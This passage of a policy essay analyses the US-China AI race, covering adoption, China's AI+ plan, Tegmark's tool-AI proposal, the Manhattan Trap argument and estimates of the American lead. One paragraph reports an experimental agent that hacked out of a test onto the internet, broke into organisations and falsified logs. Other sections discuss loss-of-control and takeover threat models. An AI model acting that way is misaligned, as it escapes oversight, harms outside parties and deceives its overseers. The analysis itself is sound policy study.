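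Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position since, with an explicit condition. In the guide they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself, and in July 2026 Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". In August they published two case studies under the title *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Three months later METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical speed. The estimate is evidence that such a discontinuity could occur, but it concerns research inside one AI company, and Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about hospitals, courts and other organisations whose limits lie outside the technology.

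### China's AI+ plan

China has made adoption a national target. In August 2025 the State Council, its cabinet, published a plan called "AI+" to put AI to work in scientific research, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, said on a January 2026 panel that the plan aims for use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 (transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*). The plan's more general goal for 2035 is an economy and society organised around AI.

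Progress towards 70 percent is hard to judge. The official China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, just before the plan, or 36.5 percent of the population. That is only a rough baseline, because the plan's figure also covers devices, so a person who buys a new phone with a built-in assistant might count towards it without ever using the assistant. Gong and the other panellists offered mostly anecdotal evidence, such as the thousand or so AI agents in use at Gong's university.

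Chinese companies are putting AI into products. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, describes a phone from ByteDance and ZTE whose assistant operates apps by itself, as well as robotaxis and delivery drones that are spreading through Chinese cities. The phones have already had trouble getting access to major apps such as WeChat. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of obstacle, which a better model does not remove because access depends on what another company will allow.

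### Whether China is racing for the frontier

Chan argues that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical products, and talk much less than American ones about AGI as a turning point in history. Planned spending is consistent with this. By early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years, and the Financial Times reported that December that ByteDance planned about $23 billion of capital spending for 2026. At those rates, the two Chinese companies would spend about 6 percent as much per year as the four American ones.

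China's low spending could mean that it doesn't want to race or that it can't. Chan thinks both are involved, since American export controls and smaller budgets rule out a direct contest over computing power. Yutong Zhang, the president of the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, told the Davos panel that her company had matched comparable models with 1 percent of the frontier laboratories' resources, and had known from the start that it could not simply add more compute. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

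The H200 chips help separate the two explanations. When Washington relaxed its controls on them, Beijing limited imports to favour Chinese chipmakers. A government that wanted the best model as soon as possible would have let its laboratories buy all the chips they could get. Beijing apparently cared more about becoming independent of American suppliers, though that could also be preparation for a longer race.

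The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that Beijing wants both frontier AI and wide adoption, and believes each helps the other. It traces the aim from a 2017 national plan that called for general AI models, through a state-backed AGI institute founded in Beijing in 2020 and a Shanghai AGI programme in April 2025. That same month Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The think tank counts the AI+ plan as a further step because it ties foundation models to national goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

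Gong says AI+ never mentions AGI, which weakens Jamestown's reading of the document. Much of the think tank's other evidence is also indirect. None of the remarks it quotes from Xi uses the term AGI, and the "general AI" competitions it describes in Inner Mongolia and Anhui were contests for applications. The Davos panel isn't neutral evidence either, because a presenter from China's state broadcaster chaired it, and Chinese officials and companies have reasons to appear uninterested in a race. Gong also said the AI+ plan doesn't mention chips, but it calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters.

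The companies' own statements are the best evidence for Jamestown's view. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI "a certainty" and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Liang has said that DeepSeek is aiming at AGI and that Chinese companies should stop merely following. The companies' models are consistent with these statements. According to Chan, DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning. Chan thinks that distillation from American models explains part of this, but that the Chinese laboratories' own innovations also matter. A company that only wanted cheap applications would have little reason to publish new research on how to train large models.

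The evidence suggests that the Chinese government is prioritizing adoption, while several Chinese companies would race harder if they had the chips. Of Sullivan and Feldman's four worlds without superintelligence, this is closest to World Eight, in which copying is easy and China is not racing. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of American ones with far less computing power, which suggests that breakthroughs are fairly easy to copy, and the state is not spending as it would in an all-out race. The next closest is World Seven, in which copying is easy and China is racing. China could move into it quickly if its chip supply improved. World Six matches China's priorities but fits less well than either, because it assumes that American breakthroughs are much harder to copy than they have been so far.

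### Whether a better model speeds up adoption

People who want to protect the American lead have a good reply to all this, which is that adoption depends partly on how good the models are. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) gives the example of SWE-bench, a test in which AI has to fix real problems from software projects. The best model in 2024 solved 1.96 percent of them, and by early 2026 a later model from the same family solved 74.2 percent. Once performance passes the point at which a tool is worth using, adoption can jump. (OpenAI said in February 2026 that a widely used version of the test had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training, so the scores probably overstate the improvement.)

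A lead in models helps adoption most when this threshold lies between the leader's best model and its rival's, because the leader's firms can then start using AI for the task while the rival's firms wait. Kahl considers the difference between the best American and Chinese models already marginal for drafting text, summarising documents, routine code and customer service, so both countries have passed the threshold and the better model adds little. For harder work, such as running a long engineering project without supervision, the leader might get there first. Its head start would then be as long as its lead in models, or longer if the firms that began early learned things that were hard for latecomers to copy.

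A stronger version of the reply is that AI could remove the obstacles to its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes the view that past technologies are a poor guide because none of them could help install itself. Electricity could not rearrange a factory, for example, but a capable AI agent could rewrite a hospital's old record system to work with new tools. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens similarly argues against Narayanan and Kapoor that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

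This argument is strongest where the obstacle is technical work that AI can do. The same review lists regulatory approval, liability, organisational change and infrastructure as reasons adoption would be delayed at any level of AI capability. An agent could prepare the paperwork for a regulator but couldn't approve it, and a company would still be responsible for the agent's mistakes. Unreliability is a middle case, because better research could fix it. The first country whose models firms could trust to work unsupervised would have a real advantage in adoption, even if its rival's models scored as well on accuracy tests.

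The reply also assumes that the country with the better model adopts it faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that more than half of working-age people use AI tools in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, the highest rates it found. Neither country makes the world's leading models. The estimates are approximate because they come largely from data on Microsoft Windows users. But they suggest that a better model can speed up adoption wherever people can use it, so an American lead gives American firms and schools a head start over foreign ones only if American companies release their models at home first or keep them there.

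## The case for controllable AI tools without a contest for dominance

Anthropic and Jeffrey Ding disagree about how a country gets ahead, but both write about which country will end up on top. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, thinks competing to end up on top is itself the mistake. His October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, subtitled "the AGI Entente Delusion", replied to Amodei's entente proposal.

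### Tegmark's tool AI strategy

Tegmark objects most to the entente's plan to scale up quickly, which he reads as racing to build AGI, or AI that matches humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. He expects companies to build it before anyone knows how to control it. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

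Instead, he wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. He thinks it can do almost everything that currently excites people about AI, such as speeding up medical research, preventing road deaths, tailoring education to each student and making production more efficient. He counts today's military AI as tool AI too, since commanders don't want to lose control of their own weapons.

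Each government would set safety standards for AI, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. The rules would be strict for dangerous products and light or absent for harmless ones. Countries adopted their existing standards to protect their own people, without waiting for rivals, and regulators later harmonised many of them to make exporting easier. Tegmark expects AI to follow the same course. Developers could not sell AGI until they had given quantitative evidence that people can control it, just as drug companies cannot sell a new drug until regulators approve it. For the most dangerous systems, the standards would cover development as well as sale. Once the United States and China both had such rules, both would have reason to press other countries to adopt them, so that companies could not move somewhere with laxer rules.

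The plan would therefore deliberately produce something like the window in World Six, except that the leader's rival would get the window too, and it would last until somebody solved the control problem. Tegmark thinks beneficial AGI would be worth waiting "another couple of decades" for.

### Whether shared gains exceed the gains from dominance

Tegmark claims that developing tool AI without a contest for dominance would enrich the United States and China by a much greater factor than either could gain by extending its dominance to the whole planet. He gives no calculation, but a rough one is possible. A country with a quarter of world output, about the American share, would become four times as rich if it took everything. If shares stayed the same, tool AI would make it richer than that only by more than quadrupling world output. Over 20 years, that requires world growth of about 7 percent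 a year, more than twice the recent rate. China has a smaller share and so would gain more by taking everything, which raises the required growth to about 9 percent.

Growth that fast is possible if AI does what its developers expect, but unlikely if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow. But the comparison is unfair to Tegmark, because no country could seize the world's output intact. Without superintelligence, a leader might hope to raise its share of that output from 25 to 30 percent, which would make it a fifth richer. Tool AI would only have to raise everyone's output by more than a fifth to leave that country better off.

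A bigger problem is that a leader could enjoy the growth and also take a larger share of it. Tegmark's argument holds only if pursuing the larger share reduces the growth, for example by cutting off trade and scientific exchange or by provoking the rival into a dangerous race. Governments also care about security, and some would accept less wealth for a larger lead over a rival they fear.

Tegmark has not kept to the idea of two contented equals. In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In his reply, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he wrote that the United States should build tool AI to strengthen its industry, science, education, healthcare and defence, and so "reinforce U.S leadership for generations to come". By late 2025 he was describing two races. One is for economic, technological and military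 dominance, which countries win by building powerful tools they can control. The other is to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He opposes only the second, so his position is compatible with wanting a national lead.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute launched a public campaign against the second race on 22 October 2025. Signatories of its *Statement on Superintelligence* want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

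The ban is narrower than Tegmark's 2024 proposal because it covers only AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so human-level AGI would remain legal. But the ban is stricter in that a developer that had proved its system safe would still need public support.

The institute published a poll with the statement. In its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Tegmark says that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But according to the poll figures in the release, 5 percent of Americans supported the present unregulated development, and 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark's 95 percent seems to be everyone who didn't support unregulated development, including people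 with no opinion.

### The Manhattan Trap

Tegmark assumes that AGI will probably escape control. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion without taking a position on how likely loss of control is. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They argue that on these assumptions the race is self-defeating, because the winner would have to get past three dangers.

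One danger of a race to superintelligence is war. Nuclear powers deter one another because each could retaliate after an attack. If superintelligence could disable a rival's retaliation, China or Russia would have reason to strike American data centres or chip plants before the United States finished building it, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The United States could escape this danger if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would have no need to race. It could try to work in secret, but the buildings and their power use would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, in which case the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. Preventing theft of the research would stop rivals from using it to keep pace, but would also give them more reason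 to attack.

The next danger is loss of control. Superintelligence would be decisive only if its abilities grew extremely fast, because with gradual growth other states would build their own versions and keep up. Fast growth would also leave researchers the least time to develop control methods, and losing control would do the most harm if the system could defeat any army.

Even if the United States avoided both dangers, the company, project leader or security agency in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the country. Katzke and Futerman think a race fought in the name of liberal democracy could end liberal democracy in the United States.

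They conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A state does better by holding back whenever *p* is above one in nine, so it could be quite suspicious of its rival and still prefer restraint.

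The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, a state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would show restraint. At 10 or above, racing would always be at least as good as restraint, and the trust dilemma would become something like a prisoner's dilemma. So the argument depends on whether a lone winner would be worse off than under mutual restraint.

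Another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. A state thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the state holds back. If it regards both outcomes as equally disastrous, it races, and it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. The example leaves out the risks of war and of tyranny at home, which would lower that threshold, but nobody knows by how much.

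### What survives when no weapon is decisive

Katzke and Futerman limit their argument, writing that the pursuit of a general technological advantage "need not include a race to ASI" (artificial superintelligence). They add that if AI improves gradually and spreads through economies as earlier technologies did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive edge, because others could keep up militarily by developing and adopting AI themselves.

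Much of the Manhattan Trap therefore doesn't apply in World Six. China has no reason to risk nuclear war over a six-month American lead in designing drugs, and whoever runs the best drug-design model can't use it to overthrow Congress. But some of the danger of losing control remains. Mateusz, writing in 2025 for Convergence Analysis, the research group where Katzke works, points out that an AI system could badly destabilise civilisation even if it couldn't give either country victory.

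Mateusz also considers what happens if states race for a decisive weapon that turns out to be unattainable. One possibility is a long standoff like the Cold War, with proxy conflicts and AI-equipped armies on both sides. Another is that one country gains a limited advantage. That might help it in negotiations or even in a war, but the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose its will.

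China could react to an American programme that it thought was aiming for dominance, even if the programme had no chance of achieving it. A leading country that wants time to use AI in medicine and schools therefore has an interest in making its programme's limits visible. Talk of an "eternal 1991", Amodei's phrase, works against that, and Katzke and Futerman cite it as something that would give China and Russia reason to worry.

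Their argument also gives little support to a treaty covering all AI. Inspectors can check an agreement most easily when a technology's military version looks different from its civilian one and the technology is not used throughout the economy. General AI meets neither condition, so Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for it to fail. They propose controls on superintelligence projects and separate agreements on things like autonomous drones, which would leave ordinary competition in AI largely alone.

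### Whether tools can be kept apart from agents

Since Tegmark published his essay, AI has become much more autonomous. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental agents had broken out of a test, he told Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* that passive chatbots were "so yesterday". He said the agent worked at its task for four and a half days, decided the best way to finish was to hack its way onto the open internet, and then broke into several other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

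Commercial pressure also favours agents over tools. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a tool carries out an instruction such as "send this email", while customers increasingly want a system that can pursue an outcome such as higher customer satisfaction. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that a system that only answers questions might be superhuman without having any goals, but that the pressure to reduce human oversight will still push developers towards autonomous agents. A drug company, for example, would probably pay more for a system that designs a molecule, orders the tests and revises the design than for one that only produces a list of candidates.

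In *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, Tegmark's colleague at the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that it is a manageable tool when it lacks at least one of them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent but narrow. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. However, an agent that can work for days on any software or research problem has a good deal of all three, and it is one of the most useful products the companies sell.

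Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, pressed Tegmark on this in a late 2025 debate, published as Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball imagined a system that had solved the open problems in mathematics, sped up many sciences including AI research, and wrote better code than any human. He expected it by about 2030 and thought it could exist without the risks Tegmark fears. He argued that a ban on superintelligence would cover it under any legal definition. Current models already fit part of his description, since they prove new theorems and do a growing share of AI companies' own research.

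Tegmark's best reply is that the law needn't define superintelligence or tools. Regulators would list the harms that society won't accept, and the company would have to show that its product was unlikely to cause them. A capable agent could therefore qualify as a tool if its developer could show that it stays within its limits. In July Tegmark added a firmer rule, that nobody should be allowed to let AI improve itself without humans. Ball had already objected that people have always used technologies to improve those same technologies, as when they made better iron with iron tools. Tegmark answered that humans had always been in the loop. That difference is real, but it is a matter of degree in a laboratory where people still approve experiments that AI designs and runs.

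The reply keeps the principle but reduces the benefits that tool AI can promise. Ball noted that aviation regulators certify things they can check, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, and that nobody has an equivalent for general AI. Tegmark's benchmark for nuclear reactors has varied a hundredfold, from a one-in-a-million yearly chance of meltdown in the essay to one in 10,000 in the debate. For AI, a more basic problem is that nobody can yet calculate the chance. Under Tegmark's rule, OpenAI's Astra, whose safety outside testers could not determine, would have had to wait, along with its uses in software and research. If tool AI means only what could pass such a test today, it excludes much of what people want from AI.

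### Whether a state that stops can trust its rival

Tegmark thinks trust matters less than people suppose because the Chinese government likes control and would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. His evidence is suggestive. China requires labels on AI-generated content and cracked down on AI companions in 2026. Elon Musk told him that Chinese officials looked dismayed in 2023 when Musk warned them that a superintelligence would run China. The chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu signed the call for a ban, and the Chinese scholars Zeng Yi and Xue Lan also backed it, as Zeng explained at an event that Pekingnology transcribed. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary writing for the think tank RUSI, argues more generally that no state has an interest in AI that nobody can control.

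Katzke and Futerman ask for more than this, because in their model a state should race if it expects its rival to race. Tegmark's argument works without trust only if both governments believe that the first superintelligence will probably escape control. President Trump, who says "whoever wins AI, wins", evidently doesn't believe this. A government that thinks it has a good chance of controlling the system will want to know what its rival is doing.

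Katzke and Futerman replied that verification need not be perfect when both sides have much to lose. They also expected a superintelligence project to be easy to spot because it would need enormous data centres dedicated to training, though they acknowledged that distributed training or more efficient methods could change that. Detection looks less certain now that pretraining uses so little of the leading companies' compute, because satellite images can show a data centre but not whether it is running customers' requests or building a successor model. Inspectors would need access to what the chips are doing, through auditors, whistleblowers or controls on the chips themselves, and this access could expose commercial and military secrets.

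Tegmark points out that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev made nuclear agreements even though they had little trust in each other. But the treaty they signed in 1979 limited missile launchers and bombers, which satellites could count.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) gives a shorter version of their argument and adds a proposal that the two countries start with a dialogue on superintelligence. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in September that they had agreed to one, which would meet by November. However, American officials now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the dialogue's stated aims would not stop either country from building superintelligence. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent listed the aims as avoiding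 misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and warning each other of serious incidents.

In November Trump and Xi also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's summit may have achieved nearly as much as the US-China relationship allows.

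American export controls on chips are part of the difficulty. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to advanced chips. A ban on superintelligence might be easier to agree on if Washington offered to relax some controls in return, but that would shrink the compute advantage that supporters of a long lead most want to protect.

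### What waiting would cost

Ball also worries that a licensing system would hold back much more than superintelligence. He expects democratic politics to widen it, so that a rule against catastrophic accidents would soon cover job losses too, and professions threatened by AI would use the regulator to protect themselves. He prefers the usual American sequence, in which people use a technology, courts make companies pay for the harm it does, and governments write standards from experience.

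Tegmark agrees that this sequence worked for cars and would keep it for most AI, but he thinks it fails for technologies where even one mistake is unacceptable, such as hydrogen bombs. Ball partly agrees, because a company that caused a pandemic could never pay for the damage.

Tegmark's favourite precedent is thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it without better evidence. Tegmark told Ball that it harmed over 100,000 American babies and that regulation followed. The actual history supports his argument better, though the same caution also delays drugs that work.

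His strongest reply on speed is that little would be lost if superintelligence took 20 years instead of three, because controllable tools could deliver most of the benefits in the meantime. Slow adoption supports this argument, since many of the gains from today's models are still to come and a pause in frontier development would not stop people from pursuing them.

But a delay could still lead to many deaths. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If superintelligence would cure it at once and tools would make no difference, a 17-year delay would lead to about 170 million deaths, or 2 percent of the people now alive. Counting only those people, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than two percentage points. If superintelligence could prevent all deaths, the delay would have to cut the risk by about 12 points. Tegmark puts the chance of losing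 control at over 90 percent if AI remains unregulated, and Ball put the chance of doom at 0.01 percent, a number he later said he had made up on the spot. Both break-even points lie between those estimates, and each cure that tool AI finds during the delay would lower them.

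## How long an AI lead lasts

A country that wants to use its AI lead to develop drugs and build factories, or to proceed more cautiously, needs to know how many months it has. In 2026, published estimates of the American lead over China ranged from a few weeks to a year. Some of that range reflects uncertainty, but much of it comes from people measuring different things.

### Months, points and percentages

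The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the measure that comes up most often. Epoch AI calculates it from models' scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each test is, so a good score on a hard test raises a model's rating more than a good score on an easy one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has 130 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150.

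The gap between the best American and Chinese models can be measured in points on a given day, or in months, by how long ago the best American model was only as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch measured the gap in months for each day from 2023 to December 2025 and found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

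These figures are backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) also estimates a forward-looking gap, the time China will need to reach what the United States has today. In July 2026, Chinese models were about six months behind on the backward-looking measure, but scaling01's trend lines projected a longer forward-looking gap. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the trend lines had Chinese models matching it in March 2027, 11 months later. A leading country planning how to use its time needs the forward-looking figure, but most published estimates are backward-looking because the forward-looking gap has to be forecast.

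A month's lead is worth more when the best models are improving faster. Epoch AI finds that they have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Older kinds of model gained six points a year. At 14 points a year, a seven-month gap is about eight points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress were twice as fast, a seven-month gap would be about 16 points.

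| Speed of the frontier | 4-month gap | 7-month gap | 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year (non-reasoning models) | 2 points | 3.5 points | 6 points |
| 14 points a year (since September 2024) | 4.7 points | 8.2 points | 14 points |
| 28 points a year (if progress doubled) | 9.3 points | 16.3 points | 28 points |

If the number of months China lags behind halved while the pace of AI progress doubled, China would be as far behind in capability as before. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point about the narrowing of the gap in 2026: "This is less months than before, but the months are denser now."

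Whether to measure the gap in months or in points depends on the use. The head start on a drug depends on the gap in months, while the gap in points helps determine whether the rival's model is good enough for a harder task at all.

Percentages are the least informative measure of an AI lead. Stanford's AI Index 2026 put the American lead at 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that it was around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Stanford's figure is based on ratings from Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The ratings have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 to all of them would shrink the percentage without changing any result. At ratings near 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, so voters prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

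That small edge is compatible with a lead of many months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported both Stanford's finding that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage and an estimate by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, that the lead was six to nine months. Both can be true if last year's best model could already answer the typical voter's question well.

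### What independent testers found

Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and models can train on public tests or very similar material. An outside tester that keeps some tests private can therefore reach a different estimate of how far a model trails its rivals. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran such an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models that were two months old, but CAISI (2026) concluded that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

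An average can mislead because the gap between the models varies by test. V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both got 96 percent on a set of mathematics competition problems, so those problems don't show which is better. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 got 44 percent and GPT-5.5 got 78. CAISI's combined ratings imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a typical task were about 14 times V4's. The two were much closer on a set of hard science questions, at 74 and 79 percent, but exam-style questions are weak evidence about which would be better at running a research project.

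CAISI got a similar result with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of two Claude models that were then at most two months old. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out, and its hacking skills similar to those of a model that was then four months old.

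Estimates of how far open-weight models lag are also rough estimates of how far China trails the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are not. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged by four months on average between January and late May 2026, counting a model as having caught up once it was no longer significantly worse than the American one. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag was six months. The six-month figure is probably the better guide, because the average difference was eight points, or about seven months at 14 points a year.

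Testers disagree about whether the open-weight gap is shrinking. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. By Epoch's looser method, the gap grew slightly, from three months in the period up to October 2025 to four in early 2026. Together, the two series don't support the claim of a technology executive quoted by NDTV that the gap is "collapsing exponentially" and will soon be gone.

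### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument became public on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was the largest open-weight model yet. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best American models in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means coding the part of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

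Others saw a smaller change. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* put the new gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine. Mowshowitz put it at four months or more and guessed six. He also noted that K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

They could disagree so widely because K3's performance is unusually uneven across tasks. It scored 1,679 in front-end coding on Arena, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It solved about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 percent, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

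The choice of index matters for the same reason. scaling01 calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was strong at both. scaling01 regards that index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a better measure of general ability.

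K3's preliminary ECI score was slightly low, and by September Epoch had raised it to 157.3 points. That still puts K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, so it was four to five months behind when Moonshot announced it. Its score was 3.2 percent below Fable 5's, so a gap of several months can look negligible as a percentage.

The United States had a clearer lead in hacking tests. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages and asked for working attacks. The most capable American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached 28.5,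 though K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the pattern, since a model that learns from another's outputs may not acquire all of the other's abilities. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire interprets the government tests as showing that K3 is closer to six months behind in hacking.

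Estimates returned to near the long-run average later in the year. In December, ChinaTalk put the gap at six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put it at six and a half. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap might grow to up to nine months.

### Models the public has not seen

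All these comparisons date a model from its release, but companies often have it earlier. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, three and a half months after Anthropic's staff did. Epoch lists held-back models as one reason its figures may be too low.

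ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to correct for this, on the grounds that Chinese companies tend to rush their models out. That would make the gap in December about eight or nine months. scaling01 thinks the apparent catch-up in July happened mainly because American companies were holding back their strongest models, given the uncertain legal position of models that might help with cyberattacks or weapons.

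A company can use an unreleased model for its own research, so the months before release count in the race to build better AI, but hospitals, schools and most factories must wait for the release. If the United States has a nine-month lead but keeps its best models private for three months, while China releases its models at once, American hospitals have only a six-month lead.

### What shortens a lead

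Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, has drawn the most attention. According to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, developers routinely do this legitimately, often to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells customers tools for it (CNAS, 2026). The dispute is about "adversarial" distillation, in which a company copies the abilities of a competitor's model without permission.

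Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, summarised Anthropic's evidence that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. She noted that the American companies treat this as a breach of their terms of service. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of those exchanges and concentrated on coding by agents. Anthropic reported another campaign in September, in which Alibaba made 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and long tasks.

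That month three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). In the same article, an unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

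The available estimates don't rule out either view. IFP estimates that distillation cuts a 13-month American lead by about half, but there is little direct evidence for this. Mowshowitz thinks K3 learned a good deal from Claude, but that this is "nothing close to the whole story". He thinks a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would have done about as well anyway.

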